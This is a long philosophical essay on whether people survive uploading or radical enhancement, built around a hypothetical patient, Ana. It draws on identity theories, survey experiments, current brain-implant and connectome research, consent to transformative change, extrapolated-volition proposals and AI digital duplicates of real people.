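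Mark Johnston proposes a compromise in which identity normally matters, but in bizarre cases, such as when someone is uploaded twice, it is reasonable to extend self-concern to both uploads. Weir replies that transhumanists are planning for exactly these cases. He argues that they would have to tell a customer that a second upload would end her existence, and that this was no great drawback.

David Lewis avoids that result by holding that two people shared a body all along and the upload separated them, so both survive. But if someone later destroys the second computer, one of them dies, even though someone psychologically continuous with her lives on. Lewis conceded that in such a case she can rationally want such a person to exist, but can't rationally want to be that person.

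Transhumanists could instead accept the intuitive view and try to show that uploading preserves the further fact. Weir considers Chalmers's argument in which silicon circuits replace the brain one per cent at a time. You should survive the first step, since if it killed you, the everyday death of neurons might be killing you too. Each later step is just like the first, so you should survive them all. Weir replies that he could probably survive having one per cent of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, but not a brain made entirely of Lego. One could object that the circuits, unlike Lego, would do what neurons do, but this assumes that preserving function preserves the person, which the argument was meant to prove. Weir adds that believers in an afterlife can trust God to get their souls there, while transhumanists have only technology, and no instrument detects souls.

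As a last option, defenders of radical enhancement could stop promising survival and value the continuities for their own sake. Weir is unsettled by the idea of leaving behind a digital replica that isn't him, and expects many readers to feel the same. People who do value continuity have a reason to choose enhancements that change them as little as possible, rather than the radical ones transhumanists propose.

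The dilemma seriously weakens the promise of defeating death. It matters less to Ana's decision, because the revisionary view, if true, also applies to people who never visit a clinic. On that view, even if Ana stayed at home, only continuities would connect her to the woman who wakes up in her bed tomorrow. Staying at home would preserve more of these continuities than uploading, but it wouldn't give her the deeper kind of survival that uploading lacks. The intuitive view, if true, sets no limit in principle on how much cleverer she could become and still be Ana.

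### Gradual replacement against scan-and-copy

Many people would trust a slow replacement of their neurons to preserve them, but think that scanning a brain, destroying it and building another produces "just a copy". Wiley and Koene argue in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2016) that this combination of views is untenable. For a fair comparison, they suppose that both methods destroy the original brain and produce the same artificial one, down to the last atom. They then introduce a third procedure, in which artificial neurons take over from all the biological ones at once.

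1. Scan-and-copy differs from instant replacement only in how far the new brain is from the old one, and distance is irrelevant to survival.
2. Instant replacement differs from gradual replacement only in speed, and speed is irrelevant to survival.
3. So either a person survives both gradual replacement and scan-and-copy, or she survives neither.

Wiley and Koene support the first premise by pointing out that even a device placed right beside a neuron is some 10 to 100 microns from it, so every method moves the neuron's function across a gap. If a gap of microns is safe and a gap of metres is fatal, there must be either an exact distance at which a person dies or a range in which the upload is, say, 30% the original person and 70% someone new. Neither option is attractive, and the same problem arises for speed. "Gradual" replacement is also faster than it sounds, since finishing in 100 days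 would mean replacing 10,000 neurons every second. With no evidence that distance or speed matters, they choose the simpler theory that neither does.

Their argument could equally be used by someone who thinks all uploading is death. They prefer to conclude that a person can survive uploading, and they compare a person to a book, which remains the same book in every printed copy. If the original brain survives the scan, they say the person has branched into two descendants with equal claims to being the original person.

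Some critics say that scan-and-copy breaks a stream of consciousness, but Wiley (2019), in *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity*, calls that claim unsubstantiated. Weber (2025) makes a better objection in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, arguing that the speed of replacement matters to identity. A tree that replaces its cells over the years is still the same tree, but if all its cells were destroyed and replaced in an instant, it would be a different tree.

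Weber explains this by *immanent causation*, in which an object's earlier states bring about its later ones. New parts need time to become established as working parts of the object before their effects count as the object's own. In his example, an object has 100 parts, and a new part becomes established after three units of time. After ten units, 97% of the parts are established if one is replaced per unit, 85% if five are, and 70% if ten are. In the last case, none of the original parts is left, but most of the current parts are established, which is enough for the object to persist. If all 100 parts are replaced at once, none of them are established.

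A gradually replaced brain would therefore be one brain that slowly turned into silicon, while instant replacement and scan-and-copy would each destroy one brain and create another. If a person survives exactly when her brain does, she could survive gradual replacement but not the other two procedures.

Weber has found a real difference besides speed. He also weakens the appeal to identical end products, since an object's history can matter as well as its structure. A perfect forgery of a painting could match the original atom for atom without being the original. But his positive argument assumes that survival requires the same continuing hardware, which patternists will reject. They think it is enough that the scanned brain causes the new one to be as it is, even if it does so through a scanner.

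Weber also accepts, as his view requires, that some cases between slow and instant change are borderline. He suggests that partial survival seems impossible because we imagine our own future from the inside, and nobody can imagine a borderline case of having an experience, but this may show only a limit of imagination.

### Becoming someone by being accepted

All these arguments treat survival as something to discover. Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human ('Mind Uploading')*, think that people partly create it. They distinguish asking whether *I* will continue as a subject of experience from asking whether others should treat the upload as Jack, with Jack's friendships, rights and duties. Their argument is roughly this:

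1. Social roles, rights and duties exist only because people collectively accept them.
2. Seen from outside, being Jack is largely a matter of having Jack's.
3. Seen from inside, Jack's sense of who he is also depends on what others have taught him, told him and remembered for him.
4. So whether an upload is Jack depends in large part on whether people accept it as Jack.

Bamford and Danaher's main example is the Dalai Lama. Tibetan Buddhists recognised a two-year-old boy as the reincarnation of the thirteenth Dalai Lama, whose disciples brought the boy up and taught him about his predecessor's life. He came to behave as they expected, and he believes that he shares an identity with the earlier Dalai Lamas. Bamford and Danaher use the case to show that a society can carry an identity from one body to another without any technology, and they don't ask readers to believe in reincarnation.

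Their cases of amnesia bear directly on Ana's memory-erasing upgrade. Scott Bolzan lost access to his memories, and the people around him worked hard to help him take up his old identity. Benjaman Kyle had nobody to help him and had to make a new identity. On this account, Ana's identity after the clinic erased her memories would depend partly on whether her sister came to collect her.

The proposal is convincing about roles but much less so about survival. Arnaud du Tilh held Martin Guerre's place in the Guerre family for three years, but he was still an impostor. A defender could say that acceptance has rules and the family misapplied them, but then something other than acceptance decides who meets the rules. Acceptance also doesn't seem to settle whether Jack will feel anything after the procedure, which is what he most wants to know. Bamford and Danaher disagree about how far to go. One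 holds that there are only beliefs about who is who, and no objective truth behind them. The other thinks this may leave something out, and that even a hermit who had never met anyone would have some identity, though a thin one.

They also predict that people would accept an upload that carries over as much information as possible, looks and acts like the original, appears soon after the original's death or takes over gradually, and avoids abrupt changes. Walker and Weber thought several of these features might preserve the person. A family could therefore find gradual replacement convincing whether or not it preserves the person.

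### What ordinary judgments can settle

The experiments on Jim, Phineas and Derek bear on these theories to very different degrees.

| View of identity | What decides whether Ana survives | Weight of ordinary judgments |
|---|---|---|
| A soul or other further fact | That fact alone | None |
| A living organism | Whether the organism is still alive | None about Ana, a little about what people mean by "person" |
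| Psychological continuity | How much continues, and how much we require | Some, in deciding how much to require |
| Narrative identity (survival isn't in question) | Not applicable, since it concerns who Ana takes herself to be | Some, because other people influence her self-conception |
| A social construct | Largely whether people accept her as Ana | A good deal |

Chalmers expects that if gradual uploading happens, most people will become convinced that it is survival, because they won't believe it is killing their friends and families. Joseph Corabi and Schneider reply, as Weir reports, that families would react the same way to a replica they couldn't tell from the original. If survival doesn't depend on opinion, that reply is right, and it applies equally to surveys, because however many participants think Ana is in the computer, their belief doesn't make it more likely that her soul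 went there.

Philosophers rely on intuitions about cases, including their own intuitions, and a survey can at least show whether other people share them. This helps clarify what "same person" means. But De Freitas and Rips more than doubled the share of people who identified with a copy by describing how it felt to be the copy, so even this evidence depends heavily on how a case is presented.

On the revisionary view, when continuity is partial, there may be no fact to discover about whether the enhanced woman is Ana, and common usage could reasonably decide whether to call her that. But if Parfit is right, the answer matters least in these cases, because Ana's reasons for concern depend on the continuities and not on what anyone calls the result.

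On a social theory, judgments about survival carry authority, but it matters who makes them. Participants in a vignette study are strangers who have read a paragraph about Jim and will never live with him. Acceptance in Bamford and Danaher's sense comes from the people who deal with someone day after day, and it can grow or fail over time. On their view, a survey is a forecast of whether an upload will be accepted. If most participants denied that the program was Ana, but her sister had talked to it every evening for a year and no longer doubted that it was Ana, the sister's judgment should count for more.

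## What this means for AI-assisted enhancement and uploading

No clinic can yet offer Ana an upgrade or an upload. Brain implants in 2026 restore lost abilities. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man paralysed by ALS who has used one at home for more than 3,800 hours, to talk with his family and keep a full-time job. A neural network turns activity in his brain's speech area into probable speech sounds, and a language model finds the most likely words. He averages 56 words a minute, about a third of the speed of ordinary conversation. Paradromics, whose first participant spoke freely through its implant in September, wants to "restore and enhance" human capabilities, and its chief executive calls the implant a conduit between human intention and AI. In November, US regulators let Neuralink begin a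 pivotal trial, though Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that this isn't approval of the device. Brain emulation has got as far as insects. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presents a complete wiring map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, with more than 166,000 neurons. AI traced the neurons through microscope images, and people checked the results. Januszewski and Jain say that modelling the 86 billion neurons of a human brain "remains out of reach".

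Mineault (2026) writes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies", although some people think we have. In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and then eats. Its *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the simulated brain has about 140,000 neurons, but that only a handful of them steer the body, through software that learned to walk by imitating real flies. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton's team showed that a simulated worm brain could also control a simulated fly's body, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. A wiring map shows how many connections there are between neurons, but not the exact strength and delay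 of each one. Recordings of brain activity could fill some of the gaps, but according to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched*, nobody had yet recorded nearly every neuron in any animal's brain at once, spike by spike.

Brunton's experiment is a warning to anyone who hopes to build uploads, because lifelike behaviour can come from the software that joins a brain to a body. Such behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the brain itself has been carried over. A program that sounded like Ana on the telephone might get its turns of phrase from a language model, and her sister would find it hard to tell. The man in Card and colleagues' study can already have his decoded sentences read out in a copy of his old voice, and they tend to be fluent even when the decoder guesses wrong.

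### From judgments to recommendations

If the technology existed, a designer who had read the experiments might adopt the rule "preserve moral character first". In a passage that Earp and colleagues quote, Strohminger and Nichols similarly recommend that future therapies for neurodegenerative disease aim to preserve moral function, because losing it damages patients' relationships. Their recommendation depends on the premise that healthcare should protect well-being, which no experiment could establish. Earp and colleagues describe four more general routes from people's judgments to norms, but don't apply them to the designer's rule, so applying them to Ana's clinic is an extrapolation.

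*Parsimony* gives ordinary judgments some weight simply because people make them. If the people an issue affects consistently make a judgment that contains a moral claim, anyone who wants to give that claim no weight has to say why. Earp and colleagues use the example of a study about a woman with late-stage dementia who seems happy and has an easily curable illness. She had earlier signed an advance directive, a document specifying when doctors should withhold treatment. Almost all the participants who thought she was still her true self said that doctors should treat her despite the directive. By parsimony, this is a reason to treat such patients, although other considerations can outweigh it.

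Preferring the simplest explanation of people's judgments gives a designer little guidance. Most of the experiments on accidents and pills asked people how much someone had changed, or whether he was still the same person, rather than what a clinic ought to protect, so the responses contain hardly any moral claims to weigh. A survey could ask patients and their families directly what an upgrade must never change, and their answers would be a better basis for a rule about what to protect.

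*Debunking* is a way of discounting a judgment. It combines an empirical premise, that some factor strongly influences the judgment, with a normative premise, that judgments under this influence are unreliable. People can dispute either one. An argument against the designer's rule might run:

1. Observers' own values strongly influence whether they think a moral change has brought someone closer to her true self.
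2. Whether Ana survives doesn't depend on observers' values.
3. So judgments about her true self are unreliable evidence about whether she survives.

A defender of the social theory of identity would reject the second premise. For everyone else, the argument shows that Ana won't cease to exist just because her character changes. There are still other reasons to protect her character, such as her sister's happiness.

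Tobia offers a further check, based on Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord's *reversal test*. Under their test, people who think it would be bad to change something in either direction have to explain why the present level happens to be the best one. For identity, Tobia suggests asking whether the verdict would be the same for an equally large change in the opposite direction. A designer who says that Ana would not survive losing her kindness, but would survive becoming kinder by the same amount, can't be relying on the size of the change alone and should say what else matters.

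*Triangulation* is for disagreements in which neither side's judgment is easy to debunk. It means adjusting each side's conclusion in light of the other's, and of law, theory and the relevant facts. When lawyers and the public disagreed about whether a man whose moral character had changed could withdraw his research data, Earp and colleagues saw two possible remedies. Someone could explain the legal concept of a person to the public, or reformers could change the concept if they decided it didn't suit research.

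People put moral character first when they rate how much someone has changed, but memory first when they choose an heir. Lawyers usually say the person is still there, and most philosophical theories of survival give morality no special role. If the designer took all this into account, the rule would keep Ana's legal identity and debts in place whatever happened to her mind. It would protect her concern for others, because her relationships depend on it, and protect her personal memories about as strongly.

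The fourth route, *pluralism*, is to accept that some disagreements won't go away. Earp and colleagues illustrate it with a study by Neiders and Dranseika, who asked people at what stage of dying they would want to be declared dead. Three of the options matched definitions that experts defend: the loss of higher brain function, the loss of all brain function, and the failure of heart and lungs. People's preferences differed widely but were stable. Since experts disagree too, Earp and colleagues conclude that people should be able to choose, within reason, which definition applies to them.

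Ana could likewise rank what she wants the clinic to protect. A mathematician might put her reasoning first, and a widow her memories of her husband. Letting people choose their own ranking seems better than imposing one on everybody, but the choice needs a limit because a person's character also affects others. Choosing when doctors should declare you dead does little harm to your neighbours, but paying to have your conscience removed might harm them a great deal. Preserving moral character first is therefore a sensible default because it protects relationships and other people's safety, though it is a poor definition of survival.

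### Testing Ana before and after

Earp and colleagues' proposal to assess moral traits before and after brain stimulation would be a good start for the clinic. Nobody seems to have published a plan for an upgrade like Ana's, but the experiments suggest that it should also track her close relationships, personal memories and abilities. These assessments would measure how much of Ana had carried over, which someone with almost any theory of survival would want to know, but they wouldn't measure survival itself.

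Behaviour would be better evidence than questionnaires, because someone who has stopped caring about people may still know how a caring person would answer. The clinic could record how often Ana rings her sister and how much of her money she gives away. Her sister could also write down shared memories without showing them to Ana, and the clinic could ask Ana about them afterwards.

The clinic should also take every measurement at least twice before the operation, because scores vary even without one. If scores on a warmth questionnaire have a standard deviation of 10 points, and people's scores on two occasions correlate at 0.8, chance differences between one person's two scores have a standard deviation of 10 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)), or about 6.3 points. Ana's score would have to fall by more than about 12 points before the clinic could be reasonably confident that she had changed. Her sister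 might well notice a smaller change, so a score that looks normal wouldn't prove her sister wrong.

In the plain upgrade, only Ana's reasoning is supposed to change, so the clinic would mainly be looking for side effects. Her sister's first impression would be poor evidence, because people may see an enhanced person as robotic before she has done anything cold. The clinic would learn more from her sister's view after they had spent a few months together. If Ana's behaviour also showed a loss of concern, the clinic should treat that as serious harm, however much her reasoning had improved.

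After the memory-erasing upgrade, the patient can't say what she has lost, and she may be quite content because she has nothing to compare her new life with. The clinic would need a record of what Ana wanted done for the patient afterward, and should ask beforehand whether Ana's sister is willing to help the patient rebuild a life. Ana might also want to know whether she could get the same gain in reasoning without the erasure. If she could, it is hard to see why she would choose this version.

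Ana's satisfaction after the indifference upgrade would be very weak evidence, because the operation would have removed the concern that might have made her object. The clinic could reasonably refuse to perform the operation even if everyone agreed that she would survive. It would matter little to her sister that the woman who no longer cared about her was numerically identical to Ana.

Ana before the operation, Ana afterwards and her family could easily disagree about whether she was "the same person". Some of that disagreement would disappear if the clinic asked narrower questions instead.

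| Question | Where to look for an answer |
|---|---|
| Does she still owe the loan? | The law, whatever anyone feels about her |
| What does she remember? | The memories her sister wrote down |
| Does she still care about her sister? | What she does, and her sister's view after some months |
| Does she want to keep the upgrade? | Ana afterwards, unless she has lost what she needs to judge it |
| Has Ana survived? | No single judge, because the theories disagree |

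The fourth question is the hardest. Ana might sign a document asking the clinic to reverse the upgrade if she stopped caring about her family, much as Parfit's Russian tried to bind himself through his wife. Tobia discusses a similar case, in which Maria signs an advance directive and develops Alzheimer's disease many years later. Some philosophers think the patient is so different from Maria that they are two people, in which case the directive wouldn't apply to the patient. An enhanced Ana could likewise argue that someone else had signed the form. Her argument would sound better the more the upgrade had changed her, but those are the cases in which the earlier Ana would have wanted the clinic to act.

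An advance directive usually applies when a patient can no longer make decisions, but the enhanced Ana would be very good at making them. Operating on a competent adult against her will would be a grave wrong, even if she had once asked for it. The clinic therefore needs earlier safeguards, the most obvious of which is to enhance her in stages and require her agreement before each one.

Enhancing Ana in stages could let small losses add up to a large one. If the clinic compared her only with how she was at the previous stage, and accepted a 5% fall in her concern for others each time, she could have about 36% of her original concern left after twenty stages (0.95^20). The clinic should compare her at every stage with the measurements taken before the first.

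### Three hazards for the designer

People tend to see an improved person as the same person, so whoever defines "better" also influences who counts as having survived. Suppose Ana's employer pays for an upgrade that improves her reasoning but also makes her work longer hours and mind less about missing birthdays. The employer might say Ana had finally become herself, while her sister might say she had lost Ana. An AI model that scored Ana's character wouldn't be neutral either, because it would reflect the standards of whoever rated its training examples. Tobia's check would be to ask whether the employer would object to an equally large change away from work and towards birthdays. If so, the employer's verdict has more to do with what it wants from Ana than with who she is.

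A proposal by Fabiano, which Earp and colleagues describe, would make this hazard worse. Fabiano argues that moral enhancement should focus on virtue because virtue is often deeply connected to personal identity, so enhancing it could preserve or even strengthen the psychological ties that make someone the same person. Even if that is right, somebody would have to decide what counts as a virtue, and a person's employer and sister would probably disagree about that.

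Framing is a hazard because it can raise acceptance without preserving anything more. The word "enabling" made some drugs more appealing, and describing a copy from the inside made people readier to identify with it. A company could use both techniques and leave its procedure exactly as it was. Brunton's worm suggests a control. The clinic could introduce families, in the same words, to two programs: an upload made from a brain scan, and an imitation based only on the person's messages. If the families accepted both equally often, their acceptance would be no evidence that the scan had preserved anything. (It would have to tell them the truth afterwards, and some of them might be very upset.)

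The third hazard is excessive caution. A clinic afraid of altering Ana's moral character might install software that detected and corrected any drift from her present values. But most people have changed their minds about something important and are glad they did. Someone whose values had been fixed at 20 would still have all the prejudices they had at that age. The advice to compare Ana with her earliest measurements has the same problem. A large change from those measurements should lead to a conversation with Ana and her family, without the software reversing anything by itself.

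One possible compromise is to protect Ana's ability to be moved by other people and to respond to reasons, while letting her opinions change. That would rule out the indifference upgrade but allow her to give up a prejudice. The distinction isn't sharp, though. Ana might use her new powers of reasoning to find an argument, perhaps even a correct one, that her sister deserves no more of her attention than any stranger does, and she would then have changed her mind for a reason.

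### Agreeing to something nobody can imagine

All these safeguards depend on Ana being able to give meaningful consent. Tubig and Klein began to doubt this while interviewing people with a family history of dementia about imaginary brain implants. One implant would improve short-term memory enough that its user might remember long shopping lists and appointments without writing them down. The interviewees could discuss the ethics of such devices in general, but some struggled when asked how having one would feel. One liked the idea of getting back the mind they had at 20, but said of going beyond that, "I have no idea what that would be like."

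This may only mean that the videos describing the devices lacked detail. Tubig and Klein think a deeper reason could be that enhancement is a transformative experience in the philosopher L. A. Paul's sense. Becoming a parent is a standard example, because nobody fully knows beforehand what it is like or how it will change what they care about. If enhancement is like this, no amount of information would let Ana imagine it properly.

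Paul's point is a problem for the usual method of rational choice, which is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Suppose Ana values her present life at 60 out of 100 and thinks the upgraded life is equally likely to be worth 90 or 40. Its expected value is 65, so by this method she should accept. But she has no good basis for the 90 or the 40, because she doesn't know what that life would be like. The upgrade may also change her values. The woman who wakes up might give the new life 95 and the old one 10, and it isn't clear why Ana should choose by that woman's scale instead of her own.

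Tubig and Klein say that whether an enhancement is transformative depends on which ability improves and by how much. They claim only that it is sometimes reasonable to call enhancement transformative. People who already have extraordinary abilities provide some evidence for this. A woman known as AJ, who remembers her own past in great detail, called her memory a burden and compared it to "a running movie that never stops". Someone who wanted a better memory for shopping lists would probably not expect that.

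Tubig and Klein don't conclude that asking people is pointless. Relatives of people with dementia have seen someone fail to find a simple word in the middle of a story, become embarrassed and lose confidence. They may find it easier than most of us to imagine what better language would do for a person. Their experience would help Ana more with the memory-erasing and indifference upgrades than with the reasoning upgrade, though Tubig and Klein don't say this. Many families have lived with the kinds of losses those two upgrades involve, but nobody has lived with someone who reasons far better than any human.

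The first people to have the plain upgrade could eventually tell others about it. Their reports would be valuable, but the upgrade may have changed their values, and any enthusiasm might be one of its effects. For now, Ana can't know that she will be glad she had it, but she can consent to the procedure, the known risks and the conditions for stopping. She can also choose it to find out what such a life is like, which is one of the reasons Paul accepts for choosing a transformative experience.

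### What a wiser Ana would want

If Ana can't imagine the result, perhaps an AI could work out what she would choose if she understood it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed something like this for humanity as a whole in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He argued that an AI far more powerful than its makers should be guided by what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It should act only where these extrapolated wishes agree.

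Yudkowsky explains extrapolation with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. You want the diamond and ask for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knew this and wanted to help would give you box B, because in one sense that is what you want. Ana's case is less simple, because an extrapolated Ana might want things that the present Ana can't recognise as good, whereas you would agree about the diamond as soon as you saw inside the box. Yudkowsky called this difficulty *distance*. A person might accept an extrapolated wish after a short explanation, or the wish might make no sense to her at all.

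Connie Rosati had raised a deeper objection nine years earlier, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). She was writing about theories of well-being, not AI. According to these theories, what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she were fully informed. Rosati's argument goes roughly like this:

1. To be fully informed about the lives open to her, a person would have to know what each of them is like from the inside.
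2. What a life is like depends on the character of the person living it, and living it changes her.
3. Someone who could take in all these lives would therefore have to be very different from the actual person.
4. The actual person can reasonably ask why the preferences of someone so different should have authority over her.

The objection applies to Ana almost word for word. After the plain upgrade, the enhanced woman may approve because she has become someone with different concerns, so her approval isn't necessarily the verdict of a wiser Ana, even though she thinks faster. Even if she is numerically the same person, her preferences shouldn't automatically overrule the ones Ana has now. Adults are numerically identical with the children they used to be, and few would want their choices settled by what they will think at 90.

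Defenders of full information theories can reply that the wiser self is only an adviser. On Peter Railton's version, we ask what she would want her less informed self to want, which may differ from what she wants for herself. An enhanced Ana could see that the ordinary Ana would be happier at home. This helps, but good advice also requires caring about the recipient, and we would have no reason to expect the enhanced Ana to care about the ordinary Ana after the indifference upgrade.

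Yudkowsky's phrase about being "more the people we wished we were" is a partial answer to Rosati, since it lets the actual person set the direction in which the AI extrapolates. Rosati herself argued something related in 1996, that the ideal conditions should be ones whose authority the person could recognise as she is now. For Ana, this would mean first asking her what sort of person she would trust to advise her. She might name someone cleverer than she is who still loved her sister. An extrapolation that met her description would deserve some weight, as long as she, and not the clinic, had written the description.

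### A digital duplicate of Ana

AI models that imitate a particular person are a much more modest technology than uploading. Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues call these models *digital duplicates* in *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people*. They can reproduce aspects or signs of someone's psychology, values and way of communicating. One proposed use is medical decision-making. The clinic could train a duplicate on Ana before her operation and consult it if her family later disagreed with the woman who woke up. The duplicate might predict quite well what the earlier Ana would have said, but it would give no better picture of an enhanced life than she could have given.

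Several philosophers have asked whether a duplicate could also provide part of what matters in survival. *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension*, by Iglesias and colleagues, argues that it might secure some of the benefits of a longer life, including some that come from relationships, even if the leading philosophical accounts wouldn't count it as literally extending the person. Karpus and Strasser start from Parfit and describe when people could and should see such duplicates as genuine extensions of their personhood. *I Contain Multitudes*, by D'Alessandro, Ford and Yankoski, argues that we need more than one design of duplicate. Ana, for example, might want one to finish her work and another to talk to her sister.

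Parfit's ideas support some of this. If what matters comes in degrees, a duplicate that carried out Ana's intentions would preserve one of the links between her and the future. But what matters in survival is supposed to give her a reason for *self-regarding* concern, and an unfinished book gives her a reason to want any competent person to finish it. Ana can care about the duplicate's success without looking forward to anything. The crude test about future pain shows the difference, because she has no selfish reason to sacrifice anything to spare a duplicate pain it can't feel. *Digital Doppelgängers* (2025), a reply to Iglesias and colleagues, claims in its full title that such duplicates will matter when conscious. That seems right about self-regarding concern but too strict otherwise, since even an unconscious duplicate can matter to a sister who finds the conversations comforting.

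Consciousness might not settle the matter either. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, Schwitzgebel considers restoring a humanlike AI from a backup. If the restored AI were hugely different, it would merely resemble the original. If the differences were smaller, its survival would be a matter of degree, which all-or-nothing terms like "same person" describe poorly. Schwitzgebel thinks we would need new words and customs for such cases.

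Ulatowski (2026) argues in *Do digital immortals dream of offline afterlives?* that Paul's problem also arises after the transition. Ana can't know what being digital would be like, and her digital replica couldn't know what life with a body is like, even though its memories came from one. It might remember swimming with her sister but be unable to conceive of being in water. This is plausible for a duplicate that had learned about swimming from Ana's messages, but less convincing for an upload that reproduced her brain in detail, because whatever lets Ana remember the cold of the water might have been copied too.
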